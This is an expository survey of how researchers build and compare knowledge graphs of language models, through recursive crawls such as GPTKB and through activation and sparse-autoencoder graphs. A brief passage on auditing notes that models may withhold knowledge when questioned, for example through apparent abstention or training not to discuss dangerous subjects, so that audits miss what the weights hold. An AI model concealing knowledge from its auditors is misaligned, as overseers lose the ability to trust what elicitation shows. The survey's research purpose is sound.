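# Comparing knowledge graphs across language models: where their knowledge converges and diverges

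## What does it mean to compare the knowledge graphs of language models?

Comparing the knowledge graphs of language models means writing out what each model has learned as a network of linked facts or concepts, then measuring how far the networks agree. The subject falls between knowledge-base research, which treats a model as a store of facts to query, and interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Both fields use the term "knowledge graph", but for rather different objects, so it needs to be defined first.

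A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to words. Given the text "Dante was born in", it computes a probability for every token (word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Chat models repeat this step to produce an answer one token at a time. Some older models, such as Google's BERT from 2018, instead fill in a missing word using the text on both sides of it.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit a very large body of text. The weights are arranged in a stack of layers. Text enters the bottom layer as lists of numbers, one list per token. Each layer updates the lists and passes them up, and the top layer's output gives the probabilities. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every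 input. In the transformer, the design behind most current models, each layer also contains attention heads, which set how much each token draws on the others.

Parametric knowledge is what a model can output from its weights alone. The weights contain no readable list of facts, so researchers need a format for writing this knowledge down. They usually use triples, which are statements of the form (subject, relation, object), such as (Nelson Mandela, award, Nobel Peace Prize). Many triples together make a knowledge graph, with entities as nodes and relations as labelled edges between them. Wikidata, a well-known knowledge graph maintained by volunteers, describes the world, whereas a language model's graph is meant to record what that model has learned, including its mistakes.

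### Two kinds of graph

An elicited graph consists of the statements a model gives when questioned. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) started from one name, the engineer Vannevar Bush, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for triples about him, and then asked about each new entity in the answers. They ended with 101 million triples on more than 2.9 million entities. They refer to the model's "knowledge (or beliefs)" because many of the statements are unconfirmed and some are false.

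An activation graph is built from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, fed a biology textbook to one of Google's Gemma models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents activations as a few active "features" from a large dictionary, and kept the features that seemed to stand for biological concepts. One of their graphs links features that tend to be active in the same stretches of text. Another links features in layer 20 to the features in layer 21 that they appear to influence. An automated step then adds readable labels to the edges. An edge between a feature for lungs and a feature for oxygen, for example, reflects something about the model's processing, but it does not mean that the model would assert any particular sentence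 about lungs. Winnicki and colleagues distinguish their graph from one of facts about named entities.

The two kinds of graph can differ even for a single model. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models of seven to nine billion weights on about 1,700 factual questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. It ranked the answers once by signals from the model's output probabilities and once by a simple classifier applied to the model's activations. The classifier ranked right answers above wrong ones on average 40% more often than the output signals did. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

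The classifier was trained separately on labelled questions, so it may extract more from the activations than the model itself uses. Still, the margin was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama (Meta's model). If elicitation misses much more of one model's knowledge than another's, their elicited graphs could differ for reasons largely unrelated to what the models encode.

### Three claims of convergence

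Saying that two models "converge" may mean that they output the same facts. It may also mean that they relate concepts in the same pattern, so that concepts close together in one model are close together in the other. Or it may mean that they compute internally in the same way, using the same features, attention heads or step-by-step procedure. None of these implies the others, as we can show with four toy models whose knowledge covers two countries and four cities.

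| Toy model | Capitals it states for France and Italy | Cities that lie close together inside it | How it finds a capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Paris, Rome | Paris with Lyon, Rome with Milan | Recalls one stored entry per country |
| B | Paris, Rome | Paris with Rome, Lyon with Milan | Scores all four cities, keeps the highest |
| C | Lyon, Milan | Paris with Lyon, Rome with Milan | Scores all four cities, keeps the highest |
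| D | Lyon, Milan | Paris with Rome, Lyon with Milan | Recalls one stored entry per country |

Models A and B agree only on the facts. A and C both arrange the cities by country, but they name different capitals and retrieve them differently. A and D share only the lookup mechanism, which holds different entries in each model. Someone who only asked the models for capitals would conclude that A and B are identical and that A and D have nothing in common.

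Real networks can also produce the same outputs through different computations. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) constructs two small networks, one with a feedback loop and one without, that compute exactly the same function. No number of input-output trials can tell them apart, but recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 on which network it is in about 17 trials. That pair is artificial, but training can produce something close to it. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) studied networks that learned clock arithmetic (8 + 6 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial) and found that some used one procedure, the "Clock", while others used a qualitatively different one, the "Pizza". Which one emerged depended on the network's width and the strength of its attention.

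Whether those networks have different parts depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) re-examined a Pizza network alongside a Clock network and concluded that, despite their low-level differences, both carry out the same abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem (a way of identifying a number from its remainders). A claim about shared parts therefore needs to specify its level of description, since two networks can match at one level and differ at another.

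Language models often seem to arrange concepts in the same way but represent them with different coordinates, even when the models are separately trained copies of one model. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared separate training runs of small transformers. The directions that stand for given features differed between runs, but matched after one activation space was rotated onto the other. Rotation changes the coordinates but preserves every distance and angle, so the concepts keep the same arrangement.

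*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) looked at attention heads instead. The researchers trained small GPT-style models from scratch, up to 50 times per design, changing only the random starting point, and searched each layer for the best match to a given head. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but fell to about 0.70 in layer 5. The residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, was much more stable than the heads.

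Two models with equal scores on factual questions can still disagree about some of the facts. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), paired networks with different training histories reached average accuracies of 98.6% and 98.5%, yet they gave different predictions on 2.7% of examples, and their internal representations differed measurably. Open-ended questions leave far more room for disagreement. In *LLMpedia* (2026), three language models each wrote an encyclopedia by expanding outward from the same starting topic, and only 7.3% of the subjects appeared in all three.

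Much of the literature nonetheless treats "universality", the idea that different networks learn the same things, as a single yes-or-no question. *What, Where, and How* (2026) criticizes this approach. It splits the question into parts and finds that, for models of program code, the parts have different answers.

### Where the comparisons came from

Treating a language model as a store of triples goes back largely to *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* by Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019). They turned known facts into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and counted a model as knowing a fact if it filled the gap correctly. Their test set, LAMA, drew on Wikidata and three other sources. They compared six models with different vocabularies, so to keep the comparison fair, they limited every model's answers to about 21,000 tokens that all six shared.

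The largest BERT model ranked the right word first for 32.3% of the Wikidata facts. A conventional extraction system scored 33.8%, but it was given sentences stating the facts and generous help in recognising the entities. BERT did far better on one-to-one relations such as "capital of" (74.5%) than on many-to-many relations (24.3%).

Petroni and colleagues argued that such scores are a lower bound on a model's knowledge, because a different wording of the sentence might recover facts that theirs missed. But the scores can also overstate that knowledge. The review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) describes later experiments in which BERT's accuracy dropped steeply when researchers added irrelevant statements or a negation to the prompt, and others in which its answers relied on superficial cues in the words. LAMA also scored each model against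 a list of facts and did not compare the models' answers with one another.

In *Language Models are Open Knowledge Graphs*, Wang, Liu and Song (2020) tried to extract whole triples from attention weights. Their program takes a sentence, such as "Dylan is a songwriter", and two noun phrases in it. Starting at "Dylan", it steps to the later word with the largest attention weight ("is", 0.3), then to "songwriter" (0.4), and adds the weights. If the total of 0.7 exceeds a threshold, the program keeps (Dylan, is, songwriter) as a candidate fact. A second stage matches the names to Wikidata entries where it can.

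Wang and colleagues used this method to compare two sizes of BERT and four of GPT-2, and larger models produced slightly better graphs within each family. On a standard extraction task, the six models scored between 28.1 and 29.7 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, while an extractor that used no pretrained language model scored 27.1. On Wikidata, the best model's lead over that extractor grew to 5.6 points. In a manual check on 100 sampled documents, 35.3% of the candidate facts that had no full counterpart in Wikidata were true. A more serious problem for comparing what models know is that each model was given the text. A triple extracted from the sentence "Dylan is a songwriter" shows how the model parses that sentence, and only indirectly what its weights contain.

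*Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models* (Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto, 2021) came closer to an activation graph. It covered nine models, from the simple word vectors of Word2Vec to BERT, GPT-2 and T5, and trained a small classifier to predict from the vectors for two concepts whether one is a kind of the other, as a poodle is a kind of dog. The correct answers came from WordNet, a hand-made hierarchy of concepts. With random vectors, the classifier did no better than chance, which suggests that its success came from the models' representations. The study then rebuilt a tree of 46 concepts that the classifier had not seen and counted the edits needed to turn it into WordNet's version. BERT's tree needed 49 edits on average, compared with 59 for Word2Vec's.

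Aspillaga and colleagues' main comparative finding is that models of one family make similar errors and that the families differ from each other, but this holds only roughly. GPT-2 scored 0.30 and T5 scored 0.69 on "taxonomic groups", a category that was hard for every model, although the study places both in the generative family. The trees also partly reflect WordNet itself, because WordNet supplied the classifier's training labels. Two models whose trees are each 50 edits away from WordNet may have trees that are close to each other or far apart.

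*Interpreting Language Models Through Knowledge Graph Extraction* (Swamy, Romanou and Jaggi, 2021) compared models directly. It reused the LAMA sentences, had each model fill the gap with its most probable word, and used a parser to extract triples from the completed sentences. It compared three fully trained models: BERT, its compressed version DistilBERT, and RoBERTa, a BERT variant trained longer on more data. It also trained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and extracted a graph after one, three, five and seven epochs (passes through the training text).

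They measured the distance between graphs in two ways. They approximated graph edit distance, which counts the additions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one graph into another. They also converted each graph into a list of 100 numbers and took the straight-line distance between the lists. The results below are for sentences about places of birth, with the fully trained RoBERTa as the reference point.

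| Model compared with finished RoBERTa | Graph edit distance | Distance between number lists |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa from scratch, 1 epoch | 141.25 | 0.2260 |
| RoBERTa from scratch, 3 epochs | 135.00 | 0.1733 |
| RoBERTa from scratch, 5 epochs | 130.50 | 0.1607 |
| RoBERTa from scratch, 7 epochs | 121.50 | 0.1605 |
| DistilBERT | 28.50 | 0.0284 |
| BERT | 16.50 | 0.0202 |

Both measures fall during training, and the fully trained models are much closer to RoBERTa than the partially trained RoBERTa models are. Another measure compared the parts of speech in each model's graph with those in a graph built from the correct answers. On general-knowledge sentences, the graph from the model trained for one epoch had a 77.9% shortfall in nouns. The shortfall was 40.5% by the third epoch and almost zero in the fully trained RoBERTa.

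The trend over training looks solid, but the ranking of the finished models does not. Swamy and colleagues also report hand-calculated edit distances for the same place-of-birth sentences, in which DistilBERT is nearer to RoBERTa (272) than BERT is (287), the reverse of the order in the table. The hand-calculated distances are also roughly ten to seventeen times as large, perhaps because the others are approximate. In addition, each model supplied only one word per sentence and the prompts supplied the rest, so any two of these graphs would overlap a good deal whatever the models predicted. It is hard to say whether 16.5 is a small number without knowing the distance between two separately trained copies of RoBERTa.

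### Why make such comparisons

One reason to compare knowledge graphs is that fixed question sets like LAMA can reveal what a model knows only about topics the experimenter thought to include. Hu and colleagues describe this as an "availability bias". Their crawl of GPT-4o-mini found substantial knowledge about art periods and hobbies, which existing knowledge bases do not cover. Two models can therefore agree on every question in a benchmark and still differ widely on topics it omits.

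Safety auditors also worry about tendencies in a new model that no existing test covers. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) call these "unknown unknowns" in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They trained a single dictionary of features on the activations of two models at once, reserving some entries for each model. With this method, they found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, one for American exceptionalism in Llama-3.1-8B, and a mechanism for refusing copyrighted material in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Strengthening or suppressing these features changed the models' answers in the expected direction.

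In tests on synthetic data with known answers, the method found more of the truly exclusive concepts than earlier versions did, but it generally raised more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken think this tradeoff is worthwhile in an audit. They compared lists of features without edges between them. A graph would also show how each model connects these features to the rest of what it represents.

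Researchers also want to know whether a finding about one model holds for others. Analyzing a model's internals is slow, and the value of the work depends a good deal on whether the result transfers. Bali and colleagues say, for example, that a circuit found in a model trained on disease data should not count as an account of the disease until it has reappeared in models trained from other random initializations. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* predicts that tools that read activations will transfer between training runs after the right rotation, and that tools tied to particular weights will transfer less well. Its evidence comes from very small models of a single design. Models of different designs lack even a starting point for transferring findings because, as *What, Where, and How* points out, the feature dictionaries of two models have no built-in correspondence.

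## How is a knowledge graph drawn out of a model by questioning it?

In LAMA, the experimenter supplied all but one word of each triple, whereas recursive questioning gives the model only a name. The model supplies the relations and the objects, and the objects provide the next names to ask about. The process resembles a web crawler following links, so researchers often call it a crawl. They call the result of a large crawl a materialization of the model's parametric knowledge.

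### The first crawls

*Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* (Cohen, Geva and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, using a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Its procedure, LMCRAWL, splits the work into many small questions, most of them preceded by a few solved examples from Wikidata. For Barack Obama, it first asks the model what other names he goes by. It then asks which relations apply to him and how else each relation could be worded. Finally, it asks for the objects of each relation separately. LMCRAWL adds "Michelle Obama" to the graph as his spouse only if at least two wordings of the relation produce that answer.

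The prompt also includes examples that teach the model to answer "Don't know". The researchers made these from questions the model got wrong. If it named a basketball player as Bill Clinton's child, for instance, they could put that question into the prompt with "Don't know" as the answer. On 20 development entities, these examples raised precision (the share of extracted facts that are correct) from 77.5% to 82.9%, while the average number of facts per entity fell from 12.5 to 10.2. Adding the alternative wordings raised the average to 13.0 facts and precision to 88.3%.

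On 100 test entities, 82.0% of the facts within two hops of the starting point were correct, compared with 43.4% for a version without the "Don't know" examples and rewordings. For 20 very famous entities, 90.9% were correct. The graph around Alan Turing looked sensible apart from a claim that computer science was named after him. Cohen and colleagues stopped at two hops, partly because of the cost and partly because errors spread when the next round of questions builds on a wrong entity. On the development entities, a two-hop graph held about 70 facts.

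### The recursive procedure, step by step

GPTKB, Hu and colleagues' crawl of GPT-4o-mini, went from 70 facts to 101 million. The main change was to ask one question per entity, because asking one per relation would not scale.

The crawl starts from a seed entity, here Vannevar Bush. Hu and colleagues think the choice of seed doesn't matter, because general knowledge is so densely linked that any seed connected to well-known entities should lead to much the same entities.

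The program then prompts the model to list all the facts it knows about the subject as triples. The prompt suggests 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and perhaps 5 or 10 for less popular ones. Without this guidance, the lists varied too little in length, though the list for Einstein should be far longer than for most people. The prompt also tells the model to return an empty list if it does not know the subject, and to include at least one "instanceOf" triple stating what kind of thing the subject is. For Bush, the model returned 41 triples, including his affiliation (MIT), his birthplace (Everett, Massachusetts) and his number of children, which was off by one.

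Next, the program has to decide which objects to ask about. MIT and Everett are named entities, so it asks about them. The number of children is a literal, a plain value such as a number, date or phrase, so the path ends there. Hu and colleagues' early crawls kept expanding into translations and other linguistic knowledge. Existing tools for recognising names, which are mostly trained on full sentences, worked poorly on bare labels, so the team had GPT-4o-mini sort the labels. Even a language model may need context for this. The label "01099" is a Dresden postcode in one triple and a band in another, so the later GPTKB 2.0 shows the model the whole triple.

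The program adds new entities to a queue and works through it breadth-first, asking about everything one hop from the seed before anything two hops away. Starting from Bush, the crawl reached MIT in one hop, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026), which presents a web tool for running smaller crawls, gives a clearer example, in which a question about the Golden Gate Bridge leads to Alcatraz and a question about Alcatraz leads to Al Capone.

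In principle, the crawl ends when the queue is empty. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2026) found that most small, single-topic crawls do end this way, depending on the model. The GPTKB crawl went ten layers deep. By then the program had asked about 5.8 million names and received a non-empty answer for 2.9 million.

The last step is consolidation. The model answers each question without seeing its earlier answers, so it may write "instanceOf" in one place and "isA" in another. GPT-4o-mini produced 788,000 distinct relation names. To merge them, the program represents each name as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for names with similar meanings. It compares each name with all the more common ones and merges it into the closest if their similarity exceeds a threshold:

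threshold = 1.4 × log(uses of this name) ÷ log(uses of the most common name)

The similarity threshold for merging two names ranges from 0.75 to 0.95 and is lower for rare names, so they disappear more easily. If the most common name has three million uses, a name with 10,000 uses needs a similarity of about 0.86 to merge, while a name with ten uses needs 0.75. Merging left 567,000 relations, and the same method reduced 103,000 classes (kinds of thing, such as "film") to 4,715. A separate step merges some duplicate entries for people, such as "John F. Kennedy" and "John Fitzgerald Kennedy".

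### Three large runs

*GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the procedure with GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) changed both the model and the procedure for the next version, GPTKB 2.0. This version attaches a short description to every entity and includes it in the question, so that a question about "Munich" specifies either the city or the 2005 film. It also merges duplicates during the crawl instead of afterwards. GPT-5.1 supplies the facts, and the cheaper GPT-5-mini sorts and matches the objects.

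| | GPTKB | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that supplied the facts | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Relations after merging | 567,000 | 381,000 | 208,000 |
| Cost of model calls | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |
| Running time | 27 hours | 18 days | 70 days |
| Triples judged true | 31% | 75.5% | 92.8% |
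| Triples judged plausible | 61% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Triples judged implausible or false | 8% | 19.5% | 1.7% |

The accuracy figures come from automatic checks of about 1,000 triples per run, in which a language model compared each triple with web search results. They are hard to compare across runs. Between the first two runs, the share of true triples more than doubled, but so did the share of false ones, because the "plausible" category almost vanished. A manual check of 100 triples from v1.5 found 75% correct, so the automatic figure for that version looks fairly reliable. The 31% for the original GPTKB probably reflects how often a few search snippets were enough to judge a triple as much as it reflects GPT-4o-mini itself.

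For GPTKB 2.0, human checkers rated 94.5% of 200 triples true. Some of the apparent improvement over v1.5 comes from the descriptions of the triples' subjects. A companion paper, *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), reports that the automatic judge rated only 80% of triples true when it could not see these descriptions. For example, a triple that names a director for "Munich" looks false to a judge who takes Munich to be the city. The 80% figure is the fairer comparison with v1.5's 75.5%, and it is only 4.5 points higher.

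The choice of model matters too. On test crawls of about 20,000 entities each, Hu and colleagues could verify 38% of the triples from GPT-4o-mini, 69% from Llama 3.1 70B and 78% from GPT-4o.

### What 100 million statements contain

*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025; originally titled *Mining the Mind*) analyzed the v1.5 graph. About 1.2 million of its entities, or 19%, are people, and another 4% are films or companies. In Wikidata, by contrast, the largest class is scholarly articles, at 38%. In a sample of 1,000 entities from v1.5, 60% belonged to the humanities and 24% to the arts, but only 0.2% to science. Relations that explain why someone or something matters, such as "notableWork", are among the most common.

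In the graph, 31.5% of nationalities are American and 12.4% are British. Only 3.6% are Indian, although India has about 18% of the world's population. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the bias towards English-speaking countries to the training text. The crawl's English prompts may also have added to the bias.

The findings on gender are harder to interpret. The graph contains 196,000 statements that someone is female and 168,000 that someone is male, which Ghosh and colleagues read as a sign of active debiasing by the developer. However, it gives a gender for only about 22% of people, so the ratio may depend on when the model includes gender. Hu and colleagues report the opposite imbalance in GPTKB 2.0, with 70,000 male and 34,000 female. I would not treat either ratio as the ratio of men to women in a model's knowledge.

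Ghosh and colleagues put the overall accuracy at 75%, well below the 90.2% that GPT-4.1 scores on MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark. The two figures measure different things, since the benchmark's designers chose its questions, while the crawl reached obscure entities. But obscurity does not seem to explain the gap, because accuracy stayed roughly level from layer to layer even as fewer and fewer of the entities appeared in Wikidata.

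They also examined 50 triples that they could not verify. In 32 of them, the subject was real but the object was wrong, often only slightly. For example, William McKinley represented Ohio's 17th congressional district, but the graph puts him in the 7th. Nine had obscure, ambiguous or non-existent subjects. The other nine had odd relations, probably because the consolidation step merged relation names that should have stayed separate. Nearly a fifth of these failures may therefore come from the clustering software rather than GPT-4.1.

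Marriage should hold in both directions, but only 16% of the "spouse" triples have a counterpart running the other way. To see whether the crawl had missed the rest, Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 directly for 100 of the missing statements. It gave the right name 9% of the time, returned nothing 13% of the time and otherwise made up an answer, so a second question would not correctly fill most of these gaps.

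### How the prompt shapes the graph

A model can produce very different graphs when the question changes. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) tested this on 500 entities that have Wikipedia articles, collecting the article and up to 20 web documents for each. Precision was the share of a model's triples supported by these texts, and recall was the share of facts in the texts covered by the model's triples.

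They tried six prompts on three models. The table shows GPTKB's single open question, LMCRAWL's relation-by-relation questions, and a version of the GPTKB prompt with a fixed list of relations from Schema.org, a standard vocabulary for describing things on web pages.

| Model | Prompt | Triples per entity | Distinct relations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | GPTKB | 25.0 | 3,347 | 70.9% |
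| GPT-5.4 | LMCRAWL | 31.4 | 1,521 | 51.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Schema.org list | 7.6 | 41 | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | GPTKB | 38.5 | 4,883 | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | LMCRAWL | 172.3 | 7,417 | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Schema.org list | 15.0 | 1,286 | 75.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | GPTKB | 6.3 | 770 | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | LMCRAWL | 74.1 | 2,634 | 43.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Schema.org list | 7.8 | 114 | 63.5% |

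GPT-5.4 returns about four times as many triples as Llama 4 Scout with the GPTKB prompt, but fewer than half as many with the LMCRAWL prompt. With LMCRAWL, Llama still returns more even without the single entity that accounts for 6,419 of its triples. Judging the models' knowledge by the size of their graphs would therefore lead to opposite conclusions depending on the prompt.

A fixed list of relations should make graphs from different models easier to compare, because they would all use the same vocabulary. Using one raised precision for all three models, but it cut recall for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek to about 12%, roughly half of what the open question achieved. GPT-5.4 stayed within the permitted relations 98–99% of the time, while DeepSeek did so only 59% of the time with the Schema.org list.

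The number of facts requested also affects the output. Giordano and Razniewski varied the suggested range for popular subjects from 5–10 facts up to 100–200, with smaller ranges for obscure ones. DeepSeek's output grew from 11 to 56 triples per entity, and its precision dropped from 69% to 49%. GPT-5.4's output grew only from 11 to 26 triples, and Llama's from 4 to 7.

Some models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. At low effort, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave no triples for 90 of the 500 entities, compared with 15 at high effort. Its recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6% as effort increased, and its precision fell from 85.3% to 76.9%. The setting made little difference to GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

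A fair comparison requires using the same prompt for every model, but these results suggest that this is not enough, because the same wording affects some models more than others. A difference between two models is more convincing if it persists across several prompts.

### Why an elicited graph is a lower bound

Hu and colleagues say their method gives a lower bound on a model's factual knowledge. A triple may be missing because the model never learned the fact, because no question covered it, or because the model could have output it but didn't.

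A program that stops crawling at the tenth layer never questions the model about names in the eleventh. GPTKB 2.0 has 38.4 million triples and a reported average of 38.4 triples per entity, which suggests that the program had asked about only around one million of the graph's 1.6 million entities. Even when the program asks about an entity, it usually asks only one question, and the answer is limited in length.

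It is harder to prove that a model is withholding what it knows. Giordano and Razniewski tested GPT-5.4 on 100 entities from each of ten domains, and it returned an empty list for 32 of the 100 people but for at most 16 entities in any other domain. They suspect deliberate abstention, perhaps a side effect of safety training, though they did not test this directly. The v1.5 graph contains only two phone numbers, one email address and no street addresses for people. Ghosh and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's knowledge is well filtered, but the graph would have the same gap if the model knew such details and had been trained not to reveal them.

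Successive OpenAI models give the strongest hint that questioning can miss knowledge a model has. On a combined score for precision and recall, GPT-5.1 reached 0.417, GPT-5.2 fell to 0.234, and later models recovered. Precision stayed high throughout, and the drop came from recall. It seems unlikely that GPT-5.2 had lost that much knowledge and its successors had regained it. Giordano and Razniewski suggest that GPT-5.2 answered more conservatively, which fits the earlier finding by Gekhman and colleagues that a model's activations can favour a correct answer that the model never gives.

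None of the 20 models in the main test recovered more than 35% of the reference facts. The scoring method explains only a little of this shortfall, because when the researchers scored the reference facts as if a model had produced them, recall was 92.9%. It is unclear how much of the rest is due to facts missing from the models and how much to facts they contain but did not output.

The bound applies only to true statements, because models also invent facts. Giordano and Razniewski questioned models on 100 entities that do not exist, such as the "Valdora Strait". GPT-5.4 produced triples for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. Duplicate entities inflate the totals further. A graph's raw size can therefore overstate a model's knowledge even though the graph omits much of what the model knows.

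A true triple that appears in the graphs of both model A and model B is reasonable evidence that both know it, barring lucky guesses. If it appears only in A's graph, B may still know it. The number of unshared triples is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on how much the two models' knowledge differs. Showing that B lacks a fact requires asking B about it directly, preferably in several ways.

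### Epistemic twins

In *Epistemic Twins* (2026), Razniewski, Ghosh and colleagues propose making these graphs a standard way to study language models. They argue that mechanistic interpretability (tracing a model's outputs back to its weights) is limited, like fixed question sets, because the experimenter has to know what to look for. An epistemic twin is a large, human-readable approximation of what a model knows or believes, built without a prior hypothesis. Giordano and colleagues describe the eventual aim as releasing a twin with each model, as developers now do with model cards (short documents about a model's intended uses and test results).

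Members of the same group acknowledge several difficulties in their papers on particular crawls. Researchers disagree about what it means for a language model to know something. The triples come without sources. A twin describes only one version of a model, so a new version needs a new crawl. If a company withdraws a model, nobody can repeat the crawl, although the existing graph then becomes more valuable as a record.

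The claim to work without hypotheses also seems too strong. The procedure assumes that knowledge consists of triples about named entities, and the filter discards everything else, including most practical skills, grammar and common sense about ordinary objects. An auditor should also bear in mind that if a model has been trained not to discuss a dangerous subject, its twin may contain little about that subject, whether or not the knowledge is still in the weights.

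Cost has so far limited this approach more than any of this. As Giordano and colleagues point out, each of the three large crawls ran once, with one seed and in one language. The model changed between crawls, and GPTKB 2.0 also changed the method, so the differences between the three graphs cannot be attributed to the models alone.

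## How is a graph built from a model's internal activations?

Building a graph from activations requires access to the numbers inside the model, whereas crawling only requires sending it questions. Outside researchers can therefore build activation graphs only for models with published weights, but these graphs do not depend on how readily the model answers. Activations are not already divided into entities and relations, so researchers must decide what the nodes and edges are. One approach is to link items whose activations are similar. Another is to link features that are active together or that seem to feed into one another. A third is to look for a function that turns a subject's activation into an object's.

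### Neighbour graphs

The simplest method feeds a list of words or sentences to the model and records the activations for each at one layer. Each item then has a vector (a list of numbers), and a program links it to the k items with the most similar vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

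Cosine similarity equals 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Item i gets an edge to item j if j is among the k items with the highest cosine similarity to i. If i has an edge to j, j may not have one back to i. With k = 1, for example, "poodle" might link to "dog" while "dog" links to "cat".

In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) computed similarities between the activations for 5,000 common English nouns in eight open models of 7 to 14 billion weights. A noun's activations depend on the text around it, so they tried four contexts: 50 web sentences containing the noun, averaged together; a question asking what the noun means; and the instructions for each of two word-association tasks. When a model split a noun into several tokens, they averaged over the tokens.

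They also subtracted the average vector of all 5,000 nouns from each noun's vector. Transformer activations tend to point in similar directions, which gives almost any two words a high cosine similarity. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Two graphs of the same model could therefore differ because only one builder subtracted the average.

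The choice of k also matters. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares families of language models by linking each word to its ten nearest words. This kind of graph describes each item's close surroundings and may split into separate clusters. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses a minimum spanning tree over the same items to capture the overall layout. The items start out separate, and a program repeatedly adds the shortest edge that joins two unconnected groups, until n − 1 edges connect all n items. Both graphs record which items are linked (relational structure) but discard how far apart they are (metric geometry).

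The nodes can also be the tokens of a single text. *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (2026) gives each pair of tokens the weight 1 ÷ (1 + distance) and keeps the spanning tree with the largest total weight. The tree shows how a layer organises one passage, but if two models split the passage into different tokens, their graphs would have different nodes.

A neighbour edge has no label, so a link between "Paris" and "France" could mean that one is the capital of the other or just that they appear in similar texts. The graph can also miss relations between distant groups of concepts. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 words for states of water with temperatures in a small Gemma model. The step from icy to boiling water and the step from 1 to 100 °C point in nearly unrelated directions. Across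 all such matched steps, the average cosine similarity was 0.07.

However, the steps formed similar patterns in the two groups. The rank correlation between the patterns was 0.62, compared with an average of 0.31 when the researchers shuffled the labels. The model therefore seems to encode how water relates to temperature, but the two groups lie far apart, so a neighbour graph would probably not connect them.

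### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single number in an activation vector usually responds to many unrelated things, so it makes a poor node. The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are easier to interpret. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the original vector from those values:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

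Here h is the model's activation vector, z lists the strengths of the features and ĥ is the reconstruction. The W's and b's are weights that the SAE learns, and σ is a function that sets most entries of z to zero. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, given by one column of W_dec. The reconstruction is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant. Training minimises

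loss = |h − ĥ|² + α × (penalty for activity in z)

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalises using many features. The popular TopK variant needs no penalty, because it keeps only the k largest entries of z. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, mostly used SAEs with 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at a time.

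The training loss does not measure what a feature means, so a feature gets a name such as "lungs" only after training, usually from a language model that is given examples of text where the feature is active.

### A graph of biological concepts

Winnicki and colleagues used two SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection for its Gemma 2 models. One was for layer 20 and the other for layer 21, and each had about 65,000 features. Many of these features respond to punctuation, formatting or general turns of phrase, so they first had to find the biological ones.

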